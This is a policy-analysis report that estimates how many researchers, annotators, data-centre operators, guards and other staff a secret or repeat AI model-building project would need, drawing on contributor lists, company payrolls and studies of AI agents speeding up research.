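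Sirovatka and colleagues also describe problems caused by having little time and computing power. They had to train the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they had finished collecting text in other languages, so it needs more tokens than DeepSeek's for the same amount of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They also tried a newer type of tokenizer that needed about 29 per cent fewer tokens for English, but they kept the standard type because they could not show, at the scale of their experiments, that the newer one improved the model. A larger group might have settled the question with bigger experiments.

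### Whether a small team is enough

Small teams built capable models in these cases, but they had help that a headcount leaves out, so the cases don't show that a small team is enough.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted to American export rules. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek notes that this figure excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes the engineers' pay. If 140 engineers cost $100,000 a year each, one year of their work would cost $14 million, two and a half times as much as the run.

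More chips can partly make up for fewer people, since a team that can test every idea at large scale doesn't need to be as good at guessing which ideas will work. It is harder for more people to make up for fewer chips. DeepSeek attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge to having used less computing power in training than its leading rivals, and planned to close the gap with more pre-training.

The second kind of help is earlier work by the same team. DeepSeek built V3.2 from an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, by continuing pre-training on about 950 billion tokens, some 6 per cent of the number it had used for V3. Most of the labour behind V3.2 therefore went into its predecessors. V3 also relied on two design features that the company had already tried out in DeepSeek-V2. A new project with 211 engineers would have none of this to build on unless it copied published weights and code.

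Borrowed methods saved Arcee a lot of work. Trinity Large uses DeepSeek's design for the experts, DeepSeek's rule for splitting text into words and punctuation, and Muon, an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) that other researchers had published. But even a repeat project needs researchers. Arcee and its partners had also used DeepSeek's method for spreading tokens evenly among the experts in two smaller models, but when they began training the large one, the router became unstable. They suspected the borrowed method, replaced its fixed-size corrections with ones that shrink as the load evens out, and finished the run. A team that could only follow instructions might have been stuck at that point.

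Another model's outputs can also replace labour. During post-training, DeepSeek passed on reasoning skills to V3 from one of its own R1 models, and it trained the final version of V4 to imitate specialist models it had built for subjects such as mathematics and coding. The same staff had built these models, so the headcount covers that work. If a developer trained on the outputs of a rival's model, its headcount would leave out the rival's researchers and human raters, who would have done part of the work. Arcee and its partners trained Trinity Large partly on synthetic data. Unless a developer reveals which models wrote such data, an outsider can't tell how much of the labour came from elsewhere.

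Other companies may have contributed staff too. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Its founder, Wenfeng Liang, also co-founded the fund and is on all three lists as a researcher or engineer. The lists don't show whether anyone who worked only for High-Flyer helped to buy, install or run the chips. Such outside help is harder to count for a team inside a big company, such as Alibaba's Qwen group, which can use the data centres, networks and lawyers of a cloud business.

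Xu, Ding and Bu (2025), in *Position*, studied the teams behind large language models and found the original papers for 134 of the 201 models on a Stanford list as of April 2024. They publish no team sizes, so their work doesn't give a typical range. Of the 115 organisations involved, 62 were companies, 29 were universities, and the rest were public or non-profit institutes and international open projects.

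Xu and colleagues found that leading technology companies and start-ups did most of the training of language models, and that much of the rapid growth in open models came from groups that fine-tuned a model someone else had pre-trained. When a small university team announces a new model, the first question is therefore whether the team pre-trained it. Meta's first Llama paper lists only 14 authors, which is rare for a model that its developer pre-trained, but Meta had thousands of other engineers.

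The published cases are also a biased sample. Developers write reports about models that worked, and a team of 25 that spent a year on a failed training run would probably publish nothing. Trinity Large and DeepSeek-V3 show that teams of their size can succeed, but they are little evidence of how often such teams do. A government planning a secret project would want a good chance of success and might hire more people than the smallest team known to have succeeded. An inspector who assumed every hidden project was as small as Trinity's would therefore tend to underestimate the number of people involved, but one who ruled out so small a project could miss it.

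With those cautions, the lists give starting ranges for the number of researchers and engineers. A repeat project aiming only for a model trained with about 10²⁴ operations might manage with 25 to 50. The upper figure is a guess at the number of unnamed people behind Trinity Large. A project that wants to stay within six months to a year of the frontier would need roughly DeepSeek's 140 to 260. There is no recent example of a team this small building a leading model, as DeepSeek's models were, by its own account, behind the best of their day. GPT-4 led the field with 137 people credited for training it, but that was in 2023, when the leaders had fewer rivals.

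## Adding the people the lists leave out

An estimate of the full workforce has to account for how much time each credited person gave and for the workers the lists omit. Starting with time is easier because the published lists at least provide a number to work from.

### From names to person-years

The conversion needs three numbers:

person-years = names × average share of working time × months on the project ÷ 12

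The number of people named as contributors to a model is public, but the share of their time they spent on it is not. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had to guess that share when they estimated staff costs for GPT-4 and three other models in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They assumed that each contributor spent between 5 and 80 per cent of full time on the model, with a median of 20 per cent.

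Multiplying the number of names by the median would give too low a total. If five people spend 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent of their time on a model, the median is 20 per cent, but together they do the work of 1.55 full-time people, an average of 31 per cent each. In the skewed (log-normal) distribution that Cottier and colleagues used, the average is about 28 per cent.

The earlier count gave 279 names for GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and published its report in March 2023, so a reasonable guess is that the project lasted 18 months, starting in September 2021. At an average share of 28 per cent, that makes 279 × 0.28 × 1.5, or about 117 person-years. The median share would give 84.

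The same calculation can use OpenAI's division between core contributors and everyone else. If the 85 core contributors gave 60 per cent of their time and the other 194 gave 15 per cent, they supplied the equivalent of 80 full-time people, or 120 person-years. Shares of 40 and 5 per cent would give 66 person-years, and shares of 90 and 40 per cent would give 231. All of these shares are assumptions, and the results vary so widely that a list of names is a poor guide to the amount of labour.

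The cost estimates offer a partial check. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. Across the four models they studied, hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total cost and research staff 29 to 49 per cent, so GPT-4's staff cost somewhere between $41 million and $94 million. At their median pay of $330,000 a year, that comes to 124 to 284 person-years. The top of the range uses Gemini's unusually high share of staff costs, so the lower half is more likely for GPT-4. The check is not independent, since it starts from nearly the same list of names (they counted 284), but it does suggest that they had in mind a project of at least a year and a half.

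For Gemini, Cottier and colleagues estimated a separate share of full-time work for each role. They counted the 428 people in the lowest category at about 1 per cent each, which together equals about four full-time people. They thought the total for Gemini might still be too high, and nobody outside Google can check it.

A low average share suits a large company that credits many part-time helpers, but it would be too low for a small team with one task. Tülu 3, a set of post-training methods and models from the research institute Ai2, had more than 20 authors and was the main work of Ai2's post-training team from mid-July to 21 November 2024. If 20 people worked on it full time, it took about seven person-years, while the 20 per cent rule would give 1.4. The seven person-years cover only post-training, because the team started from models that Meta had pre-trained.

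DeepSeek's lists have to be handled in a third way because they cover the whole research staff rather than one model's team. That staff grew from 140 to 203 in the year between V3 and V3.2, so it supplied roughly 170 person-years across everything the company made. That is more than the central estimate for GPT-4, in two-thirds of the time.

### What the payrolls add

Payroll totals are a second check on the lists, but they go out of date quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes both figures from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) put the number at roughly 2,300 for the end of 2025. An analyst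 who used that figure in autumn 2026 would have undercounted the staff by more than half.

OpenAI's numbers are less certain. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not verify the report, according to *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* in The Indian Express.

| Developer | Total staff | Technical staff | Source of the figures |
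|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 5,300 (September 2026) | about 3,000 | company filing; technical share from a company study |
| OpenAI | 4,500 (March 2026), 8,000 planned | about 2,500 if Anthropic's share applies | press report with unnamed sources |
| Google DeepMind | larger than OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 | uncertain | comparison without a total |
| xAI | uncertain | uncertain | none |
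| DeepSeek | at least 318 credited (June 2026) | 270 credited | contributor list, not a payroll |

The comparison for Google DeepMind comes from Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. Anthropic has more than doubled in size since that comparison, so the order may have changed. Even an exact total for Google DeepMind would be hard to compare with the other companies' totals. Epoch AI notes that many of OpenAI's employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind, and that some people who work on AI products may be outside a company's AI division. Its counts aim to cover permanent, full-time staff and exclude part-time data contractors.

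Technical staff's share of Anthropic's workforce fell from 61 to 56 per cent over a year, as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The figures come from a company study, *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that two of the study's four authors are economists at Anthropic, and that the company tripled in size in a year. If both changes cover the same 12 months, the number of technical staff grew about 2.75-fold, accounting for a little over half of the net increase in staff.

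"Technical staff" is still a much broader group than the people working on models. Anthropic Labs, which Observer describes as a research and development unit, develops experimental products. Epoch AI found from job advertisements that the sales-related share of open roles rose over a year from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Much of the increase was in technical jobs helping customers to use AI, so some of Anthropic's 3,000 technical staff probably work with customers.

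There is no public figure for how many of the 3,000 build models. If the share is between a fifth and a half, the number is 600 to 1,500, or 11 to 28 per cent of all employees. This range is a guess, but the lower end fits the contributor lists better, since OpenAI credited 412 people for GPT-4o, including lawyers and press staff. Two years of work by 600 people would be 1,200 person-years, ten times the central estimate for GPT-4. But a developer like Anthropic works on several models at once, and a project that built one model and then stopped would presumably need less.

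### How large the core team gets

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that at the companies that regularly release leading models, the core language modelling teams "remain small as AI companies become larger". If the number of model builders had instead grown in step with the payroll, an estimate based on the 2023 lists would now be several times too low.

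He says this is because a model is a single product, and somebody has to decide which improvements go into it. Pre-training has only a few big runs a year, and a small group makes the final decisions about the model's design and data. Adding people to that group seems impossible to him. Post-training can take in improvements almost continuously, but someone still has to combine them. A company can easily add staff for work that doesn't have to be designed jointly with the model, such as collecting data, writing evaluations and connecting the model to products. For example, a separate team can look after different versions of a model for paying developers.

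Too many people can also harm a project. The causes of failure Lambert lists include teams that force their way into an important project and managers who insist on including something from everyone.

Lambert bases the claim on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories and on his own experience at Ai2. He doesn't name the people he spoke to or give team sizes, so a reader can't tell whether "small" means 30 people or 200. The post is also a list of recommendations, and the leaders may partly have been describing how they would like their teams to work. Lambert states that his advice concerns modelling research and leaves out most of the staff at the leading companies.

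The contributor lists fit Lambert's claim fairly well. The people with a named responsibility at OpenAI and Google, and the core group at Zhipu, numbered between about 50 and 90, however long the full list was. DeepSeek's research staff grew quickly, but its lists don't separate a core group from the rest, so all the newcomers could have joined the areas he thinks are easy to expand.

A leading project probably needs 50 to 100 people with broad knowledge of the model, however many others it employs. Lambert also warns against information silos, because people need to build quickly on one another's results. That advice would be hard to follow in a hidden project that relies on compartmentation.

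### Annotators and outside experts

Some data annotators are contracted experts in subjects such as medicine or advanced mathematics. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2 contributor lists included about one annotator for every five to eight researchers and engineers. Other developers rely on contractors, who are not on contributor lists or in Epoch AI's staff counts.

One way to estimate their number is to start from the amount of material. The supervised fine-tuning runs for Tülu 3 used about a million prompts each. Suppose that a leading project used a set of the same size and paid people to write a tenth of it, at an hour and a half for each example:

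1. The work takes 100,000 × 1.5, or 150,000 hours.
2. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 83 person-years.
3. If each contractor works ten hours a week for 50 weeks, the project needs 300 people.

For secrecy, the 300 contractors matter more than the 83 person-years of work, though many of them would know little about what they were helping to build. The project would need 1,500 contractors if people wrote half of the examples instead of a tenth, and might need almost none if it relied on synthetic data. The number therefore depends more on how the examples are produced than on the size of the model.

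### The people who build and run the data centre

Cottier and colleagues left operations staff and data-centre employees out of their staff costs. Data-centre workers are often missing from AI companies' payrolls too, because the companies rent much of their computing power. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. The technicians who look after those computers work for the cloud companies or their contractors, so they are not among Anthropic's 5,300 employees. A hidden project could rent computing power only if the cloud company also kept the secret.

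The number of technicians depends partly on how often the hardware breaks. During the training of BLOOM, an open model from an international group of researchers, one or two chips failed each week in a cluster of 384 Nvidia A100s. At 1.5 failures a week for every 384 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 390 failures a week. If each takes four hours to find and repair, and a technician does 35 hours of such work a week, the cluster needs about 45 technicians for this job alone. Newer chips may fail more or less often, and repairs can wait if the system is well designed.

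Some jobs need people at all hours, whatever the number of chips. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post always staffed takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, and about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Four such posts, for example in power, cooling, networks and a control room, need 20 people. A site with 100,000 chips would then have about 65 operators. DeepSeek's 2,048-chip cluster would have about eight failures a week, too few to keep one technician busy, but would still need round-the-clock cover. Small clusters therefore need more staff per chip.

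Construction is harder to estimate, and a documented site would be a better guide than any general rule. Without one, the figures here are assumptions of 1,000 workers at the busiest time for a large new data centre, and 5,000 for a very large one or for several at once. A project that moves into an existing building with enough power may need hardly any. Trades come and go, so more people work on a site in total than at its peak. Cottier and colleagues estimated that training Gemini Ultra took about 35 megawatts of power, and on their trend the most demanding run would reach a gigawatt during 2028, nearly 30 times as much. Most of that power would need new wiring, transformers and cooling.

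Chip and equipment suppliers employ far more people than any one project needs. A model's workforce includes the engineers who come to install or repair its processors, but not the workers who package processors for hundreds of customers. A project usually deals with several suppliers. In the clusters that Cottier and colleagues studied, the AI chips made up about 44 per cent of the cost of hardware and energy, the other parts of the servers 29 per cent and the network between servers 17 per cent. A reasonable assumption is that suppliers send between 20 and 500 engineers to a leading project, depending on its size and on how much its own staff can do.

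### Security and administration

As with operators, each guard post staffed day and night takes five people, so four posts need 20 guards and ten need 50. A government would probably also want officers to check recruits' backgrounds, but their number depends on how many people the project hires.

Anthropic's payroll gives a rough ratio for administrative staff. Non-technical employees make up 44 per cent of the company, but that includes sales staff, whom a secret project would not need. If sales staff are 31 per cent of all employees, the same as their share of recent job advertisements, the other non-technical employees make up 13 per cent, or 23 for every 100 technical staff. If sales staff are only 17 per cent, as in the older advertisements, the ratio is 48 per 100. The real ratio could be higher, because some of the jobs Epoch AI counted as sales-related are technical and may belong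 to the 56 per cent of employees who are technical staff. Anthropic's administrative teams have also hired little as the company has grown, with AI taking over some routine work, so an older company or a government department might have a higher ratio.

### Computing power and research ambition

A project that adds chips needs more operators, construction workers and suppliers' engineers, but not necessarily more researchers if the training method is already known.

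The number of researchers seems to rise more slowly than computing power. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of credited people rose from 25 to 284, about 11-fold, while the total hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, about 22-fold. The 25 for GPT-3 were authors of a research paper, a stricter standard than the GPT-4 credits, so the team probably grew less than 11-fold. At DeepSeek, V4-Pro used about three times as much training compute as V3, but the list of names grew by only 60 per cent. Two comparisons don't establish a rule, and Cottier and colleagues caution against projecting research staff's share of costs from so few models.

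A project trying to lead in coding, science, images and speech needs specialists and training examples for each, as well as more tests. The Tülu 3 team aimed at about ten evaluations, while frontier laboratories, according to Lambert, work with hundreds. A project that moved from copying a known model to competing with the best would therefore need more researchers, annotators and evaluators.

Computing power and ambition are connected, though, because a leading project runs more experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing power of the final training run. The number of engineers who build the software for large clusters depends partly on computing power and partly on ambition. The number of guards depends mostly on the number of sites, and the number of administrators mostly on the number of other staff.

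### The whole workforce of a leading project

The table combines these figures for a leading project with no sales staff or public product. It counts people rather than person-years. The low, middle and high cases assume 20,000, 100,000 and 300,000 chips, with the chips in the high case spread over three sites.

| Group | Low | Middle | High | Status of the figures | Grows mainly with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
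| Researchers and engineers | 260 | 600 | 1,500 | low counted (DeepSeek-V4); middle and high assumed, as shares of Anthropic's reported staff | ambition |
| Annotators and outside experts | 30 | 300 | 1,500 | low counted (DeepSeek); middle and high assumed | ambition |
| Data-centre operators | 30 | 65 | 200 | assumed, using a reported failure rate | computing power |
| Guards | 20 | 50 | 200 | assumed | number of sites |
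| Administrative staff | 60 | 210 | 720 | assumed, using reported shares of staff and job advertisements | other staff |
| Suppliers' engineers | 20 | 100 | 500 | assumed | computing power |
| Construction workers at the peak | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | assumed | computing power |
| Total | 420 | 2,325 | 9,620 | | |
| Total without construction | 420 | 1,325 | 4,620 | | |

The low and high totals assume that the groups are either all small or all large, so most projects should fall well inside the range. The low total is probably too low for a leading project because it uses DeepSeek's research headcount, and DeepSeek's models were still behind the best ones.

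Construction workers are the largest group in the middle and high cases, and the published lists don't help estimate their number. An inspector who knew that a project was using an existing building could remove the construction row, which would cut the middle total by more than two-fifths. Better evidence about the researchers would help more in estimating how many people understand the project, since few electricians need to know what the computers are for.

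## Adjusting for known methods and AI agents

The contributor lists from 2023 show how many people it took to build a model when much of the method was new and AI agents did little of the work. A later project could save labour by using known methods and AI agents. These savings are easy to overstate, partly because some recent staff figures already include them.

### The claim that ten people could retrain GPT-4

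In a recorded discussion that OpenAI released in April 2025, staff who had built GPT-4.5 said that five to ten people could now retrain a GPT-4-class model, according to Business Insider. OpenAI had credited 137 people with training the original GPT-4, so the claim implies a team 14 to 27 times smaller.

Accounts of the discussion differ on which model a remark about "hundreds of people" referred to. Business Insider linked it to GPT-4, while Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-written summary of the recording, links it to GPT-4.5. The summary garbles one speaker's name, but it quotes the whole sentence, so its version is probably right. In that case, the speakers were comparing a new model with a repeat of an older, smaller one, and the difference between hundreds of people and ten does not show how many fewer people it would take to build the same model again.

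The summary omits the figure of five to ten people but includes the reasoning behind it, that experience and better systems had made GPT-4 easier to retrain. Those advantages belonged to OpenAI, where a small team could use the software, data and experience from the work on GPT-4.5. The speakers had worked on that model for about two years, including a year of preparation before the training run.

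OpenAI's engineers traced several seemingly unrelated errors to a single fault in PyTorch, a free software library that many developers use to train models. Anyone who downloads a repaired version of PyTorch benefits from that work, but outsiders don't benefit from the repairs the engineers made to OpenAI's own code.

The claim also didn't include a length of time. Ten people would do five person-years of work in six months or 20 in two years, and neither figure counts whoever ran the data centre.

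Building a new model takes more work when old tools are no longer good enough. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough computing power, so the engineers had to spread the run over several clusters and combine many strands of work in a short time. A repeat project can avoid that work if its training run is small enough for existing tools.

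### Lambert's estimates for documented work

Nathan Lambert, of the Tülu 3 project, writes in Interconnects that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating extensively documented work. He also thinks two to four focused engineers could apply methods like Tülu's, which more than 20 authors developed.

Going from twenty people to between two and four is a five- to tenfold reduction, so the two estimates agree. But both come from the same person and the same kind of project, and he doesn't show how he arrived at either. "Resources" includes chips as well as people.

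The saving is plausible for Tülu because most of the labour went into finding what worked. The team evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models, hundreds of them from its own experimental training runs. About 80 per cent of the experiments used the smallest model, with 8 billion weights. An engineer who follows the published recipe can skip nearly all of these experiments.

Pre-training probably offers a smaller saving. Developers describe their designs in papers but publish less about their data, their failed runs and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. Even a documented method can need fixing at full scale, as Arcee's did. A tenfold saving is therefore probably the most that known methods could give a newcomer.

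Agents are also good at repeating work that is already documented. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. The success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to the top of the scale 15 months later. Because the test supplies the code, it is closer to rerunning an experiment than to rebuilding a method from a description.

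### What copied models save

A project that downloads an open-weight model skips pre-training. About half the people who trained GPT-4 worked on pre-training, so the project could do without a similar share of its training staff and most of the computing power. If it also followed a documented post-training recipe, it could need only Lambert's two to four engineers.

Such a team would get a useful model, but only about as good as the one it started from, perhaps somewhat better in the subjects it chose to train. It would gain little of the pre-training experience it would need to build a stronger model itself. Developers often release weights without the training data or software, so a team that wanted to change something basic about the model would have to start again. Lambert notes that even moving a post-training recipe to a different base model is harder than moving it to a larger one.

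Distillation could remove most of the 300 contractors in the earlier estimate for a leading project, because the stronger model supplies worked answers that experts would otherwise write. The project would still need engineers to choose the questions, filter the answers and run the training. Lambert wrote that good practice for distillation from strong models was still far from established, but developers have had time to learn more since then.

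There are signs that the practice is common. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including laboratories training on its models' answers. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so if the percentage applies to that period, these customers paid it between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. An unknown part of that came from other kinds of misuse.

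Distillation can bring a model close to the one it copies, and sometimes past it on a particular test. But a team can't learn from distillation how to build something better than any existing model, so the method helps a project reproducing an existing model much more than a leading one.

### How much of the work AI agents do

Most of the figures on AI agents come from the two companies that sell the agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research its models were doing. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error common to those models could affect the whole index.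 The company also reported about 30,000 agents running at once, nearly six for each of its 5,300 employees.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how much human work they replace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a company study in which, by August, the agents that employees personally directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. The study found that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents do only about 1.2 hours of actual work for each human hour. Employees also spent more effort setting up and supervising agents, tasks that rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

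According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in the same month as Anthropic's figures, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent achieves. OpenAI also said it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

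People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour's work, and the published figure doesn't separate them. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people set the priorities and chose which results to pursue.

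Anthropic's share prospectus reports that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and that Anthropic says several of its operating figures haven't been verified by anyone outside the company. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to publish these figures, since it sells Claude.

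Even if the figure of 45 were accurate, it would not mean that one engineer now does the work of 45. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time and agents made it instantaneous, the engineer could at most double their output, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Amdahl's law describes this limit on the gain from speeding up one part of a process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint inside Anthropic, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

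### What outsiders found

Agents do best on tasks with a clear measure of success. The Next Web also describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine agents closed 97 per cent of a research gap using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. But few research problems come with a score that shows an agent whether its last attempt was an improvement.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents less well-defined questions, taken from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the models have improved since July, but the results suggest that agents replace engineers sooner than they replace the people who judge whether a result is sound. According to Business Today, the junior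 share of Anthropic's technical recruits fell from 27 to 9 per cent, which fits this pattern.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8 for that estimate.

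Other choices of method widen the range. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

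Extra staff could explain some of the gain, because Anthropic's payroll more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026. METR saw headcount data and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI was helping people more than it was working alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

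Employees' own estimates run much higher. In informal polls that METR examined, those using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Earlier in the year, staff had estimated a fourfold gain in output, which Anthropic considered somewhat high, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*. These answers are a poor basis for cutting an estimate of how many staff a project needs, because a person can be 12 times faster at some tasks while the company gets only twice as fast.

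No independent group has published a comparable study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a Chinese developer. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, including the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, rather than on staff. A rise in that share would be more direct evidence than a count of agents that AI is replacing staff.

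### From faster progress to fewer people

An estimate of staff needs the share of human labour that remains once agents have done their part. Two rough methods give different answers.

1. Start from Anthropic's index. If agents lead 26 per cent of the work, and supervising them takes a fifth of the labour the work used to need, then people still supply 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.79 of the original labour. The fifth is an assumption. This method ignores the help that agents give with the other 74 per cent.
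2. Start from METR's estimate. Progress is 1.9 times as fast, which is a gain of 0.9, and about 80 per cent of the gain comes from AI. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If speed rose in proportion to the number of researchers, the old speed would need 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.58 of the people.

A central value of 0.7 lies between the two. The second method gives 0.4 to 0.9 when applied to METR's widest range, and a project without good agents would have a value of 1, so 0.4 to 1 is a fair range.

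The second method assumes that speed rises in proportion to staff, which is doubtful. Lambert's remarks about large teams suggest that doubling a team less than doubles its speed. If so, a given gain in speed can replace more people than the second method estimates. But no company has shown such a saving in practice. Anthropic's payroll grew more than fivefold from the end of 2024 to September 2026, which suggests that it used agents to do more work rather than to employ fewer people.

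### A repeat project

Suppose a government wants a model about as good as GPT-4 and already has the chips. The estimate has to start from a team that did the work when it was new, so the earlier figure of about 117 person-years for GPT-4 is suitable. DeepSeek's and Arcee's teams would be a poor starting point because they used published methods, so their headcounts already reflect the saving from those methods.

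person-years = original labour × share left after known methods × share left after agents

Lambert's tenfold figure would cut the labour to 0.1 of the original once the methods are known. A newcomer has to rebuild software and data that OpenAI already had, so 0.25 is a more cautious central value, and 0.5 allows for a government that finds the published methods hard to apply. Both 0.25 and 0.5 are judgements. Using the central value gives 117 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 20 person-years.

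The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Central value | Range | Resulting person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labour, in person-years | 117 | 66 to 231 | 12 to 40 |
| Share left after known methods | 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 8 to 41 |
| Share left after agents | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1 | 12 to 29 |

The saving from known methods matters most, changing the estimate fivefold. The value for agents gets far more attention but changes it by a factor of 2.5. The estimate ranges from three person-years with every assumption at its lowest to 116 with every assumption at its highest.

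Three person-years is implausibly low for a newcomer. The OpenAI and Lambert figures add up to seven to 14 people, if the first covers only pre-training, and both are for experienced staff with good tools. The central estimate of 20 people for a year is close to the 23 people credited with Trinity Large, a more recent model that also had a separate data team. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though Trinity's team may also have had other work.

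Spreading the work over two years would reduce the team to ten, but ten people might not have all the skills the project needs. A one-year project that has to pre-train its own model would probably need 20 to 40 researchers and engineers. One that starts from an open-weight model could manage with fewer than ten.

### A leading project

The calculation for a leading project starts from 600 researchers and engineers, the middle figure in the earlier table. That figure comes from Anthropic's payroll in September 2026, when agents were already doing much of the coding, so multiplying it by 0.7 would count the saving from agents twice.

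The adjustment for agents depends on how the project's agents compare with those Anthropic had in autumn 2026. A project with equally good agents would still need 600 people. METR's figure implies that a project without useful agents would need 1.7 times as many, or 1,020, to work at the same speed. If agents improved enough to halve the remaining labour, it would need 300. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the study.

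Known methods help a leading project reach the limit of published knowledge. Anthropic's staff also had unpublished knowledge, which a new project would have to rediscover or gain by hiring people who have it. Multiplying by 0.8 to 1.3 for the combined effect gives 480 to 780 people, but there is no direct evidence for that range.

The largest uncertainty is still the number of model builders at a leading company. The earlier range ran from 260 to 1,500, an almost sixfold difference, while the assumptions about agents change the answer by a factor of 3.4. An official figure for how many of Anthropic's 3,000 technical staff build models would improve the estimate more than another study of agents.

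The next table adds the other workers. The leading project keeps the earlier middle figures for annotators, operators, guards and suppliers' engineers. The repeat project uses mostly synthetic data and has one small site in an existing building, with 20 operators to cover four posts and 20 guards to cover another four. Both projects have 35 administrative staff for every 100 researchers and engineers. Neither count includes construction workers.

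| Group | Repeat project | Leading project, agents halve the labour | Leading project, agents as in autumn 2026 | Leading project, no useful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 20 | 300 | 600 | 1,020 |
| Annotators and outside experts | 10 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Data-centre operators | 20 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Guards | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Administrative staff | 7 | 105 | 210 | 357 |
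| Suppliers' engineers | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 87 | 920 | 1,325 | 1,892 |

Researchers make up less than a quarter of the repeat project's staff. Depending on how much work known methods save, the project needs between eight and 41 researchers, but its total staff ranges only from 71 to 115, because a small site needs nearly the same number of guards and operators however many researchers it has. AI agents also can't replace the technicians who swap failed chips.

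### Fewer people, more chips

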